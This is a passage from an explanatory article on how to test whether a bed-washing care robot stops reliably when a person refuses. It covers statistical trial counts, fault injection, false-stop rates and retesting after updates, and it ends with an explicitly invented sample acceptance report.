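*Active Contact Sensing for Robust Robot-to-Human Object Handover* (2026) suggests two more precautions. Three raters judged videos without knowing which program controlled the robot, and they agreed well (0.803, where 1 is perfect). The researchers also blindfolded their 12 participants so that they could not compensate for the robot's mistakes. A blindfold would spoil a washing trial, since seeing the pad approach may be what makes someone refuse. But volunteers adapt, and a person whose quiet "stop" has failed once will say it louder next time. The tester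 should therefore report each person's first refusal separately, because it is closest to what a new resident would do.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose the robot misses a share p of withdrawals. If the trials are independent, its chance of getting through n of them without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a claim that the miss rate is below p with 95% confidence, the tester needs enough trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

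(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For a miss rate of 1%, this gives 298.1, so the tester needs 299 trials. For 0.1%, it gives 2,994.2, or 2,995 trials. *Physical AI* (2026) approximates the upper limit on the miss rate as 3/n after n trials without a failure. After 20 such trials, the exact limit is 13.9%, so a robot that stops all 20 times in a sales demonstration could still miss one withdrawal in eight.

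Misses make the test much longer:

| Misses during the test | Trials needed to support 1% | Trials needed to support 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 628 | 6,294 |

The tester has to choose a row in advance. A robot that misses exactly 1% of withdrawals has a 5% chance of completing 299 trials without a miss, so a manufacturer who kept repeating the test would probably pass within 14 attempts. The report should therefore list every attempt. A good robot can also fail by bad luck. One with a true miss rate of 0.5% would pass the 299-trial test only 22% of the time. *CORE-RL* (2026) notes that the number of trials needed rises steeply as the true failure rate approaches the limit.

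The right limit on the miss rate depends on how often people withdraw consent. In a home with 20 residents who each withdraw consent once a week, a 1% miss rate means about one miss every five weeks, and a 0.1% rate means about one a year.

### Counting people as well as trials

All these figures assume independent trials, but repeated trials on one person are not independent. If the robot cannot recognise a woman's speech on Monday, it probably won't recognise it on Tuesday either. For the same reason, 299 successes with one person are only weak evidence that the robot will understand someone else.

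Suppose 32 people, as many as tried HuggieBot 2.0, each withdraw consent ten times without a miss. Entering 320 trials in the formula gives a limit of 0.9%. But the number of people is 32, and for the share of people with whom the robot fails, the limit is

1 − 0.05^(1/32) ≈ 8.9%

If the robot could never recognise refusals from 5% of the population, there would be a 19% chance that the 32 included none of those people. Repeated trials do help to find people with whom the robot fails only sometimes. If it missed half of one person's signals, ten refusals from that person would almost certainly include at least one miss, and the chance would be 65% if it missed a tenth of them.

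Other robot researchers reach the same conclusion about what to count. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) warns against treating linked jobs within one run as independent, and *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) argues that a claim about unfamiliar objects depends on the number of objects tested. To support a claim that the robot fails with at most 5% of people, the tester needs 59 people without a failure. Lowering that limit to 1% requires 299. Few manufacturers could recruit 299 disabled volunteers before a first sale, so most should state the 5% limit and keep counting once the robot is in use.

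An overall figure can also hide a weak spot. If 280 of 299 successful trials used a spoken "stop" and only 19 used a push, the upper limit on the failure rate for pushes is 14.6%. The report should therefore give separate results for each signal, body region, type of disability and stage of the task. Testing every combination is impractical, because four signals, four regions, four groups of people and three stages make 192 combinations, which would require 57,408 trials at 299 each. Dummies can cover most of the regions and stages, where the differences are largely mechanical. Volunteers' time is better spent on the signals and disabilities that the robot handles least reliably.

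### Breaking the robot on purpose

A robot may stop reliably until a part fails. The tester should cause faults both before a wash and during one, using a dummy:

| Fault | How to cause it | Acceptable response |
|---|---|---|
| Dead microphone | Disconnect it | Refuses to start; during a wash, lifts the pad and calls a carer |
| Slipped force sensor | Loosen its mounting, or freeze its reading | Detects that the reading does not fit the movement, lifts the pad and calls a carer |
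| Lost network | Cut the connection, then play "stop" | Stops within the usual time |
| Partial stop | Block the command to one motor controller | The whole robot stops |
| Overloaded computer | Run other software at full load | Stops within the usual time |

A dead microphone is easy to overlook because the robot detects no speech, just as it would if the person were content and silent. The robot could check the microphone by playing a short tone and listening for it. If a force sensor has slipped, a robot that uses the false reading to decide how to retreat might press harder on the person. The tester should therefore measure the pad's movement as well as confirm that an alarm sounded.

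### Measuring false stops

A robot that stopped at random every few seconds would catch many withdrawals by chance, so tests should report the rate of false stops alongside the miss rate. The best measure is false stops per hour of wanted contact. False alarms from the SVM fall detector were reported in the same way, at 0.05 to 0.15 per hour. If a washing robot makes no false stops in 30 hours of wanted contact, the 95% upper confidence limit on its false-stop rate is about 3/30, or 0.1 per hour, which is one in every 60 ten-minute washes.

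The 30 hours should include coughing, shivering, reaching for a drink and a television on which somebody says "stop". Marra and colleagues tested handovers in a similar way, using taps, shakes and pulls in the wrong direction that should not have made the robot let go. On ten recordings, software that used only the latest force reading crossed the threshold for release 51 times, while software that used about 0.9 seconds of readings crossed it three times. Waiting for a sustained pull makes sense when letting go too soon would drop a box, but during a wash it could delay the robot's response to a withdrawal by most of a second. The tester should therefore always report misses, response times and false stops for the same settings.

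### After updates and in daily use

A software update can undo any of these results. *ROBOGATE* (2026) describes a useful way to retest factory robots, in which a new version must pass five thresholds at once. Some are fixed, such as no collisions, and others are relative, such as missing no more than 1.2 times as many grasps as a baseline. But if a relative limit let each version miss 1.2 times as many withdrawals as the one before, the miss rate could double in four updates. A washing robot should therefore always have to meet the original pass mark.

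The manufacturer should repeat all the dummy trials and the fault tests after a change to the sensors, the stop channel or the retreat. It should also run new trials with people after a change to how the robot recognises signals. Simulation can replace only a limited share of the real trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes a way to combine simulated and real trials that saves up to a quarter of the real ones when the two agree closely, and none when they do not.

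Once the robot is in use, its logs should record faults as well as stops, but they cannot show the refusals it missed. A carer should therefore ask the person after each wash whether the robot ever carried on when they wanted it to stop. If the person cannot answer, a trained observer should watch a sample of washes. If the robot misses a clear refusal, the care home should take it out of use until someone has found the cause. The manufacturer should pool the records from every home. A fall in refusals is also worth investigating, in case people have given up trying to stop the robot.

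### A sample acceptance report

The results below are invented, but the limits follow from them at 95% confidence.

| Item | Finding |
|---|---|
| Robot | One-armed washing robot, software version 4.2 |
| Use requested | Washing the arms, lower legs, upper back and neck of adults in bed |
| Pass mark | Pad off the skin within 1 second of a clear refusal, no more than 5 N of added force, no return without new permission |
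| Earlier attempts | One, with version 4.1, which missed 2 of 1,140 refusals by dummies |
| Dummies: arms, legs and back | No misses in 2,995 trials; miss rate below 0.1% under these conditions |
| Dummies: neck | 4 late stops in 300 trials, the slowest 1.6 seconds; true rate could be about 3% |
| Volunteers with clear speech | No misses with any of 40 people; the robot could still fail with up to 7% of such people |
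| Volunteers with slurred speech | Spoken "stop" missed at least once with 2 of 20 people; could be up to 28% of such people |
| Wishes never signalled | 11, from 6 people, most of whom said they had not wanted to be a nuisance |
| False stops | 5 in 40 hours, or one in 48 ten-minute washes; could be as frequent as one in 23 |
| Faults | Passed with a dead microphone, lost network, partial stop and overloaded computer; failed with a slipped force sensor, when the pad stayed on the skin for 6 seconds |
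| Not tested | People with advanced dementia, people who freeze, and washes involving a second robot |
| Decision | Rejected until the manufacturer corrects the sensor fault and repeats the dummy and fault tests |
| Conditions if it then passes | No washing of the neck; a carer in the room; anyone with slurred speech must have a second stop signal that has worked for them in practice |
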